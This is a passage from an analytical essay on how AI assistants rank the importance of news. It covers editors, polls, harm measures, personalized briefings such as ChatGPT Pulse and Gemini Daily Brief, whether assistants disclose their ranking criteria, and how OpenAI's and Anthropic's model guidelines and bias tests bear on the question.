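Their method is more useful for news than their results are, because it measures the gaps between priorities as well as their order. Spearman's ρ ignores those gaps. For example, two assistants might both rank present harm first, relevance to the reader second and long-run effect third, but one gives them weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and the other gives them 0.8, 0.11 and 0.09. The order is the same, so ρ is 1. The invented scores used earlier were 8, 2 and 3 for the earthquake and 3, 9 and 5 for the budget. With those scores, the first assistant puts the budget ahead, by 5.6 to 4.65, and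 the second puts the earthquake ahead, by 6.9 to 3.8.

### The missing audits

Hardly anyone seems to have asked current assistants "What matters today?" and published a systematic comparison of the answers. Existing audits narrow the choice of news in advance. Suzgun and colleagues asked about details of stories that the BBC had already chosen. Minici and colleagues supplied the topics, and Miyazaki and Thompson named a Senate race in each question. In 2024, Fletcher, Adami and Nielsen asked for the top headlines, but from a particular news site. Geiß came closest by measuring which issues the chatbots emphasized, though only within one country's election campaign.

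ISPR's *Revisiting Agenda-Setting Theory in the Age of AI* advertised a special issue of the journal *Communication and Change*, with papers due in October 2025. University of Florida's *Use of AI as an integrated entity can help achieve communication goals* (2026) describes a resulting article in the journal, which proposes treating people and the AI systems they use as combined actors that affect which topics seem important. The article is conceptual and does not test any assistant's answers.

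An audit would not be especially large. Running each of five assistants 20 times a day for 30 days would produce 3,000 answers, about a fifth as many as Miyazaki and Thompson collected. Deciding what to compare the answers with is probably harder. Until somebody does an audit, the best guess is that assistants mostly follow front pages when asked a plain question about the news. Geiß's results support this, and so does the fact that assistants find today's events largely by reading news sites. The guess could be wrong for any particular assistant, especially in how it treats events abroad.

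### Professional editors

Editors are the obvious candidates to set the standard, since deciding what matters is already their job. The Norwegian government's *Strengthen editorial media* gives part of the case for them. It distinguishes individual opinions from information produced according to journalistic principles and methods, and warns that social media algorithms, which prioritize engaging content, can skew people's perception of the news. Editors can also know things about a story that aren't in its text, such as whether a minister's resignation was expected, and a newspaper's readers have someone to complain to.

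The main objection is that editors also choose stories for reasons other than importance. NTNU's *Stefan Geiss*, a profile of Geiß's research, lists audiences, sources, colleagues, superiors and competitors as groups that influence journalists' decisions. It also lists a 2024 interview whose Norwegian headline says that there are hardly more crises than before, but more crisis stories. An assistant that copied front pages would also copy the effects of these pressures, and its users could not tell which stories were there because of them.

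What editors cover can also depend on what politicians talk about. In *The EU on the agenda?*, Graneng and Goldberg attribute the historically low profile of Norway's relationship with the European Union largely to parties that avoided the issue to limit conflict within and between them. When politicians say little about a subject, reporters have fewer events to report, and an assistant that relies on their reporting has less to find. According to the Norwegian government, access to paid news services rises with age, education and income, so editors who depend on subscriptions also have a reason to give more weight to the interests of older and richer readers.

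Someone would also have to choose the editors. *The Telegraph* and *The Sun* differed enormously in how often their lead stories had magnitude as a news value, and averaging the two would produce a front page that no editor had approved. News organizations could avoid this problem by running their own assistants. According to *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), the Norwegian outlets TV2, Dagbladet and VG all planned in January 2025 to offer chatbots that answered readers' questions about politics, but they shelved the plans, at least for that year's election, partly because readers in user tests showed little interest. VG did launch a general chatbot that spring but did not connect it with its election coverage.

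### The public's stated concerns

A second possibility is to ask people what they care about. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) proposes a "Citizen Agenda", in which citizens state their priorities before an election so that parties' programmes and debates can respond to them. AI could help citizens find the ten priorities on which they agree most. The proposal concerns politics, but the argument also applies to news. If the news is meant to help people govern themselves, they should have a say in what it covers, and a poll includes people who do not work in a newsroom or pay for a newspaper.

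An assistant following this standard could also bring up subjects that parties prefer to avoid. Graneng and Goldberg distinguish how much attention voters want an issue to get, how much they think it gets and how much it actually gets. An audit of assistants could use the same distinction. For example, if voters wanted much more discussion of the European Union than newspapers provided, researchers could check whether an assistant's answers were closer to what voters wanted or to what newspapers covered.

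People can hardly ask for news of something they have never heard of. They learn about most distant problems from the media, so a poll that asks for the most important problem partly measures what the media covered last month. An assistant that ranked stories by such a poll might then repeat editors' earlier priorities. This objection comes from agenda-setting research, and it applies most to foreign events and less to prices, schools and hospitals, which people know from their own lives.

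A majority's concerns can also crowd out those of smaller groups. Suppose 3% of a country's people belong to a minority whose language is about to disappear from schools. This could be the year's most important event for them and still not reach the top ten in a national poll. Lau and colleagues mention a similar worry about training models on people's ratings, which tends to converge on majority preferences and may marginalize other viewpoints.

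### A measure of harm or need

Some would prefer to rank events by their effects on people rather than by anyone's opinion of them. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that distance makes no moral difference to whether we ought to help someone in need. He was writing about famine relief, not journalism, but a news ranking based on that principle would place an earthquake equally high whether it struck Italy or Bangladesh. Galtung and Ruge wanted more coverage of ordinary people and distant countries, but they did not propose ranking events by harm.

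Health statisticians already have a unit that could be used to rank events, the disability-adjusted life year, which stands for one lost year of healthy life. Suppose an earthquake kills 400 people who would each have lived another 40 healthy years, and an epidemic takes two healthy years from each of 10,000 people. The earthquake comes to 16,000 years and the epidemic to 20,000, so the epidemic ranks higher, even if it produced no dramatic pictures. This method is attractive because readers can inspect the sum and dispute each of its parts.

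The main moral objection comes from the political philosopher David Miller, who argues in *On Nationality* (1995) that people have special obligations to their fellow nationals. If so, a user's national news may deserve extra weight even when events elsewhere do more harm. Under Singer's principle, any difference between Italy and Bangladesh in the paired test is a fault in the assistant, but on Miller's view an Italian user could reasonably expect the Italian earthquake to rank higher. Miller's argument does not justify that ranking for a user in Canada.

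A harm measure also leaves out much of what people follow the news for. A minister's resignation, a court ruling or a change of government may harm nobody at first but affect millions later, and estimating those effects takes the kind of political judgment the measure was supposed to replace. Harm figures are also often unreliable when the user asks. For example, early death tolls from earthquakes can be far too low, particularly in remote areas.

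Ranking by harm and ranking by need can also give different results. A ranking by harm done puts the earthquake, which has already killed 400 people, above a famine that may have killed very few so far. A ranking by need might put the famine first if aid could still prevent it, because attention could still save lives. Whoever picks the "objective measure" is therefore still making a choice of values.

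### The developer's published principles

The company that builds an assistant already influences its priorities through training and standing instructions. It could publish the standard it wants the assistant to use. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters* similarly suggests requiring companies to develop internal policies on elections and voting advice, including ones to limit bias and inaccuracy, and says that independent auditors could examine the policies and the quality of the advice. A published standard for news would give outsiders something definite to criticize. Unlike a poll or a front page, it could also specify how to treat domestic and foreign events, or slow and sudden developments.

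But a company's owner may have political aims, and users did not elect the owner. Chalmers University of Technology contrasts most AI companies, which seem to want fairly neutral texts, with xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, has said that Grok should be more in line with his own views. Publishing such a principle would be honest, but it would not make the principle a fair basis for ranking the news for everybody. The researcher Stefan Schmid, quoted by the German science news service idw, considers language models' potential to subtly influence political opinions a serious threat to democracy, partly because users find it hard to notice. The study behind the quotation concludes that the EU's two main laws in this area, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, deal with this kind of bias only as a by-product of broader rules on safety and content moderation.

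Principles can also be too vague to determine which news comes first. A commitment to present political disputes even-handedly governs how an assistant describes the argument over a budget, but not whether the budget should come before an earthquake. If a company instead wrote that a disaster's severity matters more than its distance from the user, auditors could run the paired test for users in Rome and Dhaka and report whether the assistant complied.

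Precise rules would be easier to exploit, though. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* reports that political parties are already optimizing their messages for AI to dominate its recommendations. If a rule gave extra weight to the number of people affected, every party and campaign group would have a reason to open its press releases with the largest number it could defend.

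## Briefings built from a user's own interests

Assistants could also judge the importance of news by the user's own interests, and several companies already build products that do this. The idea is older than chatbots. An earlier Google service, Your News Update, chose audio news partly by the listener's interests. Assistants now have much more information about their users and can send a briefing before anyone asks for it.

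With a daily briefing, the assistant also decides whether the news comes up at all, a choice users make for themselves when they ask "What is the most important news today?" OpenAI argues for such briefings in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) by saying that asking is "limited by what you know to ask for". Google's *Release Notes* describe a similar move for Gemini in 2026, from answering questions to working proactively.

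### ChatGPT Pulse and scheduled tasks

OpenAI launched Pulse in September 2025 for subscribers to its Pro plan. Each night it went through a user's past chats, feedback and memories (facts that ChatGPT stores about a user between conversations) and researched whatever seemed most relevant. It could also read the user's Gmail and Google Calendar with permission. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) reported that users would get five to ten cards a day. News shared this limited space with personal topics such as dinner ideas or triathlon training.

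OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* lists what influenced the choice of topics: memories, ratings of earlier cards, direct requests, connected apps, and "News & trends". Only "News & trends" brought in general news, and even there OpenAI wanted topics relevant to the user, including ones adjacent to what the user had already explored. The company aimed to balance personalization with discovery but did not say how it weighed them. A user could not find out how many cards went to general news, or how big an event had to be to displace a card based on their own interests.

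OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026 after concluding that unprompted updates work best when they are personalized, lead to action and let the user steer them. Scheduled tasks, which replaced Pulse, carry out an instruction at set times. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, free accounts can now have three active tasks, each running at most once a day.

For anyone who wants to know how a briefing chooses its items, this is an improvement, because the instruction is a text that the user can read and edit. A forum thread, *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, reproduces one that Justin Bleuel of the ChatGPT team wrote to replace Pulse. It asks for four to six items and gives an order of priority:

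1. next steps on the user's recent projects or questions
2. deadlines, appointments, bills and other practical matters
3. developments in topics the user follows
4. ideas and resources connected to the user's goals
5. one "adjacent discovery" that the user probably would not have asked about

News is third on the list and is limited to topics the user already follows. A distant earthquake would probably be included only if it counted as the adjacent discovery. The instruction also asks ChatGPT to explain why each item is relevant that day, so the user gets a reason for every item in the briefing but not for anything left out.

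The selection of stories depends on both the instruction and the user's data. OpenAI lets people share a task through a link that includes the instruction but not the creator's chats or memories. Two people can therefore run the same task and get briefings with nothing in common.

### Alexa+ and Google's briefings

Alexa+, Amazon's voice assistant, offers a news briefing. According to Amazon's *What Is Briefing with Alexa+?*, it summarizes local, national and global articles that Amazon licenses from the Associated Press, Reuters, *The Washington Post* and more than 200 other outlets. Users can ask for it with "What's my daily briefing?" or "What are today's headlines?" Users who ask the second question get the personalized briefing even though they haven't mentioned their interests.

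Amazon's help pages do not explain how Alexa+ ranks articles or how much of the briefing is general news. PPC Land reports that Amazon has not disclosed the commercial terms of its deals with publishers either, so outsiders cannot check whether those terms affect the choice of stories. All Prime members now get Alexa+ free, according to Hively (2026) in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*.

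Daily Brief, one of Google's several briefings, organizes the user's day. Its product page, Google's *Daily Brief*, promises "the most important things that need your attention" and names Gmail, Google Calendar and the user's Gemini chats as the sources, but no news outlets. Yet Google's *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* recommends Daily Brief as the perfect way to answer "what should I care about today?" Google is answering a question about salience with what is essentially a to-do list. Li (2026), in *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*, reports that Daily Brief began in May 2026 as a feature for subscribers and has been free in the United States since September.

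Dreambeans, an experimental app, uses more of the user's data, including photos, YouTube history and search history if the user connects them. It turns this data into a daily set of illustrated stories about places to visit, topics to explore or events to attend. According to Google Labs' *Dreambeans*, the app is available to all adults in the United States and India.

Google says its Google News app combines top local, national and world headlines with stories tailored to the user. The app also has a daily audio briefing. In *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*, Loew (2026) announced in August that Android users could choose the briefing's topics. Gemini has its own version of scheduled tasks, called Tasks, which became free in the United States in November, according to Komando (2026) in *How to make Gemini brief you every morning for free*.

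The companies give users these main controls:

| Briefing | What the user can see | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | the full instruction and earlier results | any part of the instruction, and the schedule |
| Alexa+ briefing | the chosen topics and places | topics, cities and regions |
| Gemini Daily Brief | the source of each item, such as an email | connected apps, and ratings of items |
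| Dreambeans | a history of the user's feedback | connected apps, and what to show more or less of |
| Google News audio briefing | the outlet behind each story, with a link | topics |

Daily Brief may get more controls. Android Authority found an unreleased "Customize your brief" button in the code of Google's app, with options to prioritize or follow topics. None of the controls in the table lets the user see which items were almost included in the briefing.

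### The case for personal relevance

When a user asks what news matters, an assistant with a memory can often fill in facts about the user that the question leaves out. A newspaper prints one front page for everybody, but an assistant that remembers a user's questions about a variable-rate mortgage can tell that an interest rate rise affects that user. Choosing news by personal relevance also helps people whose interests would lose out in a national poll, such as speakers of a minority language.

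The other main argument is about who has the right to decide. If each user's briefing follows that user's priorities, nobody has to accept an editor's or a company's view of how much a death abroad should count against a tax rise at home. This argument is strongest when users have stated their priorities. Stating them also seems to make briefings more useful. Many students who tried OpenAI's Pulse before its launch began to find it useful only once they told it what they wanted to see.

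The argument from missing facts is weaker than it may seem, because an assistant can use facts about a user without making that user's interests the only standard. A ranking by harm, for example, could move up a flood warning for the town where the user lives.

### Two users and five places

Suppose a homeowner and a student in the same country ask the same assistant for the most important news on the same day. The homeowner's past chats are about a mortgage, a knee injury and football, and the student's are about malaria, cheap flights and guitars. (Even without stored chats, personal details in the query changed what chatbots emphasized in Geiß's Norwegian test.) The assistant has room for five stories and has made three lists:

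| Rank | General news | Homeowner's interests | Student's interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | earthquake abroad kills 400 | interest rate rise | malaria vaccine trial |
| 2 | interest rate rise | bank withdraws its cheapest mortgages | airline strike |
| 3 | minister's resignation | football manager sacked | guitar maker goes bankrupt |
| 4 | ambulance strike | study of knee surgery | new mosquito species |
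| 5 | malaria vaccine trial | plan for a new stadium | new budget air route |

It fills the personal places first and then adds the highest general stories that the user does not already have. The result depends heavily on the split:

| Personal places | General places | General stories the homeowner gets | General stories the student gets | Stories in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | none | none | 0 |
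| 4 | 1 | earthquake | earthquake | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | earthquake, resignation | earthquake, rate rise | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | earthquake, resignation, ambulance strike | earthquake, rate rise, resignation | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | earthquake, resignation, ambulance strike, vaccine trial | earthquake, rate rise, resignation, ambulance strike | 5 |

With five personal places, neither user learns that 400 people have died. With only one personal place, both users get the same five stories in a different order, because each user's top personal story is also on the general list. But each user misses their other four personal stories. The homeowner doesn't see the one about withdrawn mortgages, and the student doesn't see the one about the airline strike.

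The assistant also has to decide what counts as personal. Suppose it classifies the rate rise only as general news and reserves four places in each user's briefing for personal news. The homeowner then gets the stories about mortgages, the manager, the knee study and the stadium, plus the earthquake, but not the rate rise, which may matter more to the homeowner than anything else that day.

### What a chat history leaves out

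Past chats mostly show what people wanted help with. The homeowner may have asked thirty questions about the knee and none about disasters abroad because an assistant can help with exercises but can do little about an earthquake. The homeowner may still think the earthquake is far more important. Feedback can easily fix some mistakes of this kind. OpenAI warned that Pulse might give tips for a project the user had already finished, and a reviewer for Android Authority found that Daily Brief kept bringing up emails the reviewer had ignored on purpose. But the homeowner asked for a judgment about what is important, and even a perfect record of their interests would not contain one.

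Inferring interests also involves choices that the user does not see. The student's questions about malaria could come from an interest in global health, a biology course or a planned trip, and the assistant would pick different stories in each case. Other interests never appear in the data the assistant sees. If the homeowner's sister lives near the earthquake and the two of them talk by phone, the assistant has no reason to treat the disaster as personal. Daily Brief links each item to its source, so a user can see that an item came from a particular email and object to it, but the links can't reveal an interest that the assistant missed.

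A briefing may also reflect the company's interests. The same reviewer complained that Daily Brief repeatedly suggested finding more ways to use Google's Gemini tools, which probably mattered more to Google than to the reviewer.

People may also want to hear about things they did not know to ask about. OpenAI made this argument for Pulse, and it is partly right, because the student could hear about the vaccine results without knowing they were due. But a briefing built from earlier questions mostly covers related subjects. A user who has never asked about a country is unlikely to hear about it this way until something there affects a subject the user already follows.

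### Reserved places and editable criteria

One remedy is to reserve a fixed share of every briefing for general news. Users could check this by counting the general news stories, and in the example, one reserved place is enough to tell both users about the earthquake. Bleuel's instruction also reserves a place, but for something adjacent to the user's interests, so it could go to a story about a new kind of guitar string.

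Somebody still has to choose a standard for filling the places reserved for general news. If the assistant ranked general news by lives at stake, the vaccine trial might come first and the earthquake second. With one general place, the homeowner would then get the vaccine trial and hear nothing about the earthquake. The student, who already has the vaccine trial as a personal story, would get the earthquake. The fewer general places there are, the more the ranking matters.

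A fixed number of places for general news also won't suit every day. One place is too few on the day a war breaks out and may be too many on a quiet Sunday. The assistant could let very large events replace personal stories, but somebody would have to decide how large an event must be. Some users do not want general news in their briefing at all. Reserving a place or two by default and letting users change the number would respect their choice without assuming that everyone else wants the same.

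The other remedy is to let users write the criteria. Komando's sample instruction for Gemini is to list the five items that matter most to someone in the user's job, skip press releases, and say so in one line if nothing important happened. This states whose interests count, but the model still decides which items "matter most." A user worried about missing other news could add, "Give two of the five places to the events that affect the most people anywhere, whether or not I have asked about them."

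The assistant then has to follow the instruction. In mid-2026, the blogger dantaylorwatt gave ChatGPT and Gemini the same instructions for a daily round-up of AI and media news (*Using AI to create a personalised daily briefing*). ChatGPT's sample edition kept to the subject and to the previous 24 hours, but the next morning's briefing repeated a story it had already sent, this time from another outlet. Gemini returned eight stories, none from the previous 24 hours. This was one person's trial, and both products have changed since.

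Editable criteria also help only the people who edit them. The same blogger expects that most people will not configure a briefing and will wait for one they can switch on with a single tap. If so, the company's default will determine the proportion of personal to general news in most users' briefings. OpenAI, Amazon and Google do not state that proportion in their help pages.

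## Whether the assistant should say that the choice rests on values

Whatever default a company sets, its assistant can either tell users what standard of importance an answer follows or leave them to guess. The issue is hard to avoid when somebody asks, "What is the most important thing happening in the world?" The question calls for a single answer, and because it doesn't include the word "today", that answer could be a slow development as well as an event from that morning.

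### Five ways to answer

Suppose that a war in its third year kills about 2,000 people a month, and an earthquake killed 400 people yesterday. A famine has killed few people so far but could kill 30,000 within a year, and a new malaria vaccine has just done well in a trial. An assistant might answer in any of these ways:

| Kind of answer | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Flat ranking | "The war, now in its third year. The earthquake comes second." |
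| Ranking with its criterion stated | "Counting deaths over the past month, the war, with about 2,000. The earthquake comes second, with 400." |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean what is doing the most harm now, what will matter most in the long run, or what affects you most?" |
| Several rankings | "By deaths over the past month, the war. By deaths expected over the next year, the famine. By possible effect over twenty years, the malaria vaccine." |
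| Referral to editors | "Of six front pages from six countries, four lead with the war and two with the earthquake. Here are the links." |

The flat ranking takes a few seconds to read, but it presents a value judgment in the same tone as a fact. That would be fine on the day a large war broke out, because hardly anyone would dispute the order.

The assistant can state its criterion by adding six words, "Counting deaths over the past month". The user can then work out that a disaster whose deaths are mostly still to come would score low. But the assistant still chose the criterion, and a user may assume that a death count is the natural measure because it comes with numbers.

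The clarifying question leaves the value judgment to the user, apart from the choice of options. It is no use until the user replies, and some users will have no view about which option they meant. It also costs everybody a reply, whereas a ranking with a stated criterion costs a reply only to people who want a different one. Suppose a reply takes 5 seconds and 30% of users want a different criterion. Asking first costs 5 seconds per user. Answering first costs 0.3 × (5 + *r*) seconds on average, where *r* is the time it takes to read the unwanted answer. The costs are equal when *r* is about 12 seconds. On these invented figures, an assistant should answer first if the answer is two sentences long and ask first if it is a ten-minute audio briefing. A scheduled briefing could ask once, when the user sets it up. (The sum assumes that users notice the stated criterion and know which one they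 would prefer.)

The user learns the most from several rankings, including that the war and the famine swap places when the period changes from last month to next year. But somebody who asked for one thing gets three, and may have wanted a recommendation. A voice assistant would need half a minute or more to read out all three with a few sentences of detail on each.

The referral passes the judgment to editors whose papers the user can name and inspect. The user has to do more work, since they must open the links to learn much. The assistant also picks the six papers, and the referral leaves out the famine unless one of them leads with it.

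For a typed question, it is probably best for the assistant to rank by one stated criterion and mention another only if it would change which story comes first. For example, it could say, "The war is the biggest story by deaths over the past month, but the famine could kill more people over the next year."

### Google's Top Stories

Google already refers people to news outlets for some breaking news by showing its Top Stories carousel of articles instead of an AI Overview. In the Reuters Institute's examples from British searches about the Iran war, Google showed the carousel when people searched for the latest news and an AI Overview when they searched for background.

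Journalists write the articles and headlines in the carousel, and each article carries the name of its outlet, but Google's software picks the articles and their order. Somebody who searches for the war has already chosen the subject, so the carousel helps them choose which reports of the war to read but doesn't help them decide whether the war matters more than the famine. Google may be worried mainly about accuracy, since early reports of breaking news are often wrong and a summary would repeat the errors. The carousel is therefore a precedent for referring people to editors, but weak evidence that Google sees its own rankings as value judgments.

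### The case for saying so

Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that there are "plenty of ways to be deceptive using only true facts". A friend who answered "the war" would deceive nobody, because people would recognize the answer as an opinion. An assistant's answer is easier to mistake for a finding because it follows a search and comes with links.

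In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains why the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, contains detailed rules instead of relying on a clever model to work out the right behaviour. OpenAI argues that models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that intelligence alone does not determine the trade-offs. That argument was about rules for models, but it applies equally well to ranking the war and the famine. A company that accepts it has little excuse for an assistant that presents its own ranking as settled.

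Users can also disagree more effectively if they know the criterion. If the assistant answers only "the war", a user can object but can't tell whether it overlooked the famine or considered it and ranked it lower. A user who is told that the ranking is based on deaths over the past month can ask for one based on expected deaths over the next year instead.

Knowing the criterion matters especially when the news concerns the assistant's maker. The legal scholar Yuval Shany criticizes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its assistant, Claude, for avoiding the hard question of how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic fits with its commitment to an information environment people can trust (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). One example given there is a user who wants to compare Claude with its competitors. A user who asks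 for the day's most important news while Anthropic is facing a lawsuit is in a similar position. If Claude has stated its criterion and leaves the lawsuit out, the user can at least check the omission against it.

The last argument is about scale. An editor's habits affect one paper's readers, whereas OpenAI (2025) describes its models as part of systems that interact with "hundreds of millions of users". Anthropic makes a related argument in its constitution, that Claude's position and influence on society make honesty "even more crucial" for Claude than for a human (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

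The number of people an assistant reaches is a weaker reason for disclosure than it first appears, however. If an assistant tells ten million people that it ranks news by deaths over the past month, and nearly all of them accept the default, then nearly all of them still hear about the war and not the famine, though they better understand why. Someone who mainly worries that one standard reaches so many people should prefer several rankings, or different defaults in different assistants.

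### The case against, with replies

People who want a quick answer may resent reading about criteria. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 39% of people who use chatbots for news said one reason was that AI is faster than other ways of getting it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. This preference for speed is a good argument against asking a question first and a fair one against giving several rankings, but it is hardly an argument against adding six words. In the same survey, slightly more people (42%) said they wanted more depth or explanation.

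Users would also soon stop reading a caveat such as "importance is subjective" if it ended every answer. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it promised fewer "caveats" that interrupt the flow of conversation. Later that month it cut down on teaser-style phrases such as "If you want…", which an assistant might use to offer a ranking by another criterion. The pressure towards shorter answers continued on October 29, when OpenAI published a new Model Spec and also made GPT-6's answers more concise for people on free accounts, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

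One way to tell a useful statement from boilerplate is to ask whether it would fit any answer. "Importance is subjective" fits every list, but users learn something about this one from "Counting deaths over the past month", which would be false of most lists. The assistant can also skip the statement when one event leads by nearly any standard. OpenAI's March update targeted caveats, but it also reduced "overly declarative phrasing", which fairly describes the flat ranking.

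Newspapers do not explain each front page, and few readers complain, so an assistant's defenders could reasonably ask why it should meet a higher standard. Part of the reply is that readers know whose front page they are reading. Also, a paper can lead with the war without claiming that it is the most important thing happening in the world, while an assistant that is asked what the most important thing is and answers "The war" does make that claim. Explaining is also much easier for an assistant, which can fit its explanation to one question, while a paper would have to give up space to explain its front page to readers who mostly have not asked. Still, the comparison shows that leaving out the criterion is an ordinary practice, and it would be unfair to call every unexplained ranking dishonest.

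The most serious of these objections is that stressing uncertainty can suggest that all rankings are equally good. A user who keeps reading that importance depends on values might conclude that a celebrity quarrel has as good a claim to first place as a famine. That would be a worse mistake than overrating the war. A story that scores lower than another on every reasonable criterion should rank below it, however the criteria are weighted. The assistant can avoid the mistake by specifying which parts of the ranking depend on values and which don't. For example, "The war or the famine comes first, depending on whether you count last month or next year" acknowledges a real disagreement about those two stories without suggesting that any other story could come first.

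A study of Facebook gives some idea of how users might react. *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (Eslami et al., 2015) reports what happened when 40 users were shown which of their friends' posts Facebook had left out of their feeds. More than half had not known that Facebook filtered posts, and some were angry at first. Over time, the users were about as satisfied with Facebook as before and felt more in control of it. However, they saw the rejected items themselves, which none of the five kinds of answer would show.

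Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, varied how much explanation students received for their grades, which software calculated by adjusting marks from their classmates. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless it explained how it had calculated the grade. Adding more detail, including the raw marks, removed the benefit. If users react to news rankings in the same way, a short statement of the criterion would help most with those who dislike the result, and a long one could undo that benefit. But students have much more at stake in a grade than most users have in whether the war or the famine comes first, so the effects on news may be smaller.

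### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to use good judgment where their instructions do not explicitly address the situation. Instructions often do not explicitly address open questions about the news.

The new Spec keeps objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it thinks they would like to hear it. OpenAI had explained in March that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that an explicit instruction keeps any change visible. OpenAI also promises never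 to use system messages, its standing instructions to the model, to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products such as ChatGPT.

It's unclear how these commitments apply to ranking news. A system message that told ChatGPT to praise one party would clearly break them, but one that told it to open news summaries with politics might not, because news has no objective order and many editors lead with politics.

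OpenAI also added guidance on using past chats and memories as evidence of what people want, which for news can conflict with the rule about perspectives. Leading with interest rates seems sensible if a user has asked thirty questions about a mortgage. But leading every briefing with crimes by immigrants because a user has complained about immigrants in ten chats seems more like telling the user what they want to hear. In both cases the model infers from past chats which events to put first, and stating the reason ("because you often ask about mortgages") would let the user reject that inference.

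The Spec gives some support both to offering several rankings and to asking clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that GPT should cover all the readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and should seek clarification as needed. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, already listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours, along with an objective point of view and "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

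KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new text also adds a principle on supporting users in understanding and deciding for themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment. Silently using deaths in the past month as the measure of importance, for a user who might care more about the next year, is a mild case of this. The passage also covers much graver matters, including decisions about what a future society should choose, so OpenAI probably did not have a list of news stories in mind.

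OpenAI has addressed selective emphasis most directly in its rule against steering users in pursuit of an agenda, which in the October 2025 version of the Spec covered "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints." A model that leaves out a famine because its search returned mostly war stories would not obviously break that rule, because it has no agenda and has omitted an event rather than a viewpoint. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

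Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It says Claude should not try to create false impressions with true statements, including through "selective emphasis". Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. These principles support stating the criterion behind a ranking, at least when the user would otherwise take the ranking for a fact. They don't determine whether the war or the famine should come first, because any short answer has to emphasize something.

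Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI mostly gives its models principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. An outsider can more easily check whether a model followed a rule, such as stating the criterion whenever the ranking depends on it, than whether Claude showed good character in picking the war. But both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

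### What the companies' bias tests examine

Both companies have tested their models for political bias, but the tests cover how a model treats a topic, not which topics it would choose.

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses a method called Paired Prompts to check whether a model responds differently to matched requests from opposite political sides. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of one prompt to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, strengthens healthcare and another to argue that it weakens healthcare. If the model writes a full essay for one and only a few lines for the other, it does badly on even-handedness. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the test also measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer.

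According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the company built its prompts from a list of tasks that users commonly ask for and a list of topics. Before any model saw a prompt, Anthropic had therefore decided that healthcare was worth asking about. Its own standard, quoted in Fortune (2025), is to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". A model could fully meet that standard on healthcare and still never mention it when asked what matters in American politics.

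Even political bias, the narrower question, is hard to measure. Anthropic used Claude models as graders and checked them against OpenAI's GPT-5 on 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but failed to engage with the request. Axios quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

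OpenAI had run its own test a month earlier and found, Axios reports, that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any previous OpenAI model. Like Anthropic, OpenAI supplied the topics. It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics and varied the political slant of the wording. Among other things, it measured whether an answer covered one side of an issue more fully than the other. That comes closer to measuring selection than Anthropic's test does, but the model was still selecting only among arguments about a topic that OpenAI had raised.

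A test of topic choice would have to ask an open question, such as "What are the most important issues in this election?", and record which issues each model names over many runs. Someone would then need to decide which lists were fair, and Stray's definition of neutrality offers one way to do that. For a controversial topic, Stray proposes that as many people as possible on each side should say the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that the same percentage of each side should approve.

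Suppose researchers showed three lists of issues to voters on the left and the right:

| List | Approval on the left | Approval on the right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% |
| B | 55% | 55% |
| C | 20% | 20% |

Stray's definition favours list B, because list A pleases one side much more than the other and list C is equally unpopular with both. The definition is harder to apply to "What is the most important thing happening in the world?", because people who disagree about that do not fall into two sides. They differ over how much weight to give domestic or foreign news, the present or the future, and deaths or politics. A list could satisfy left and right equally while leaving out everything that people under 25 care about. Approval also depends on what voters have already heard about, so neither side will object to a list that omits the famine if no outlet has covered it.

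### When the stated criterion is not the real one

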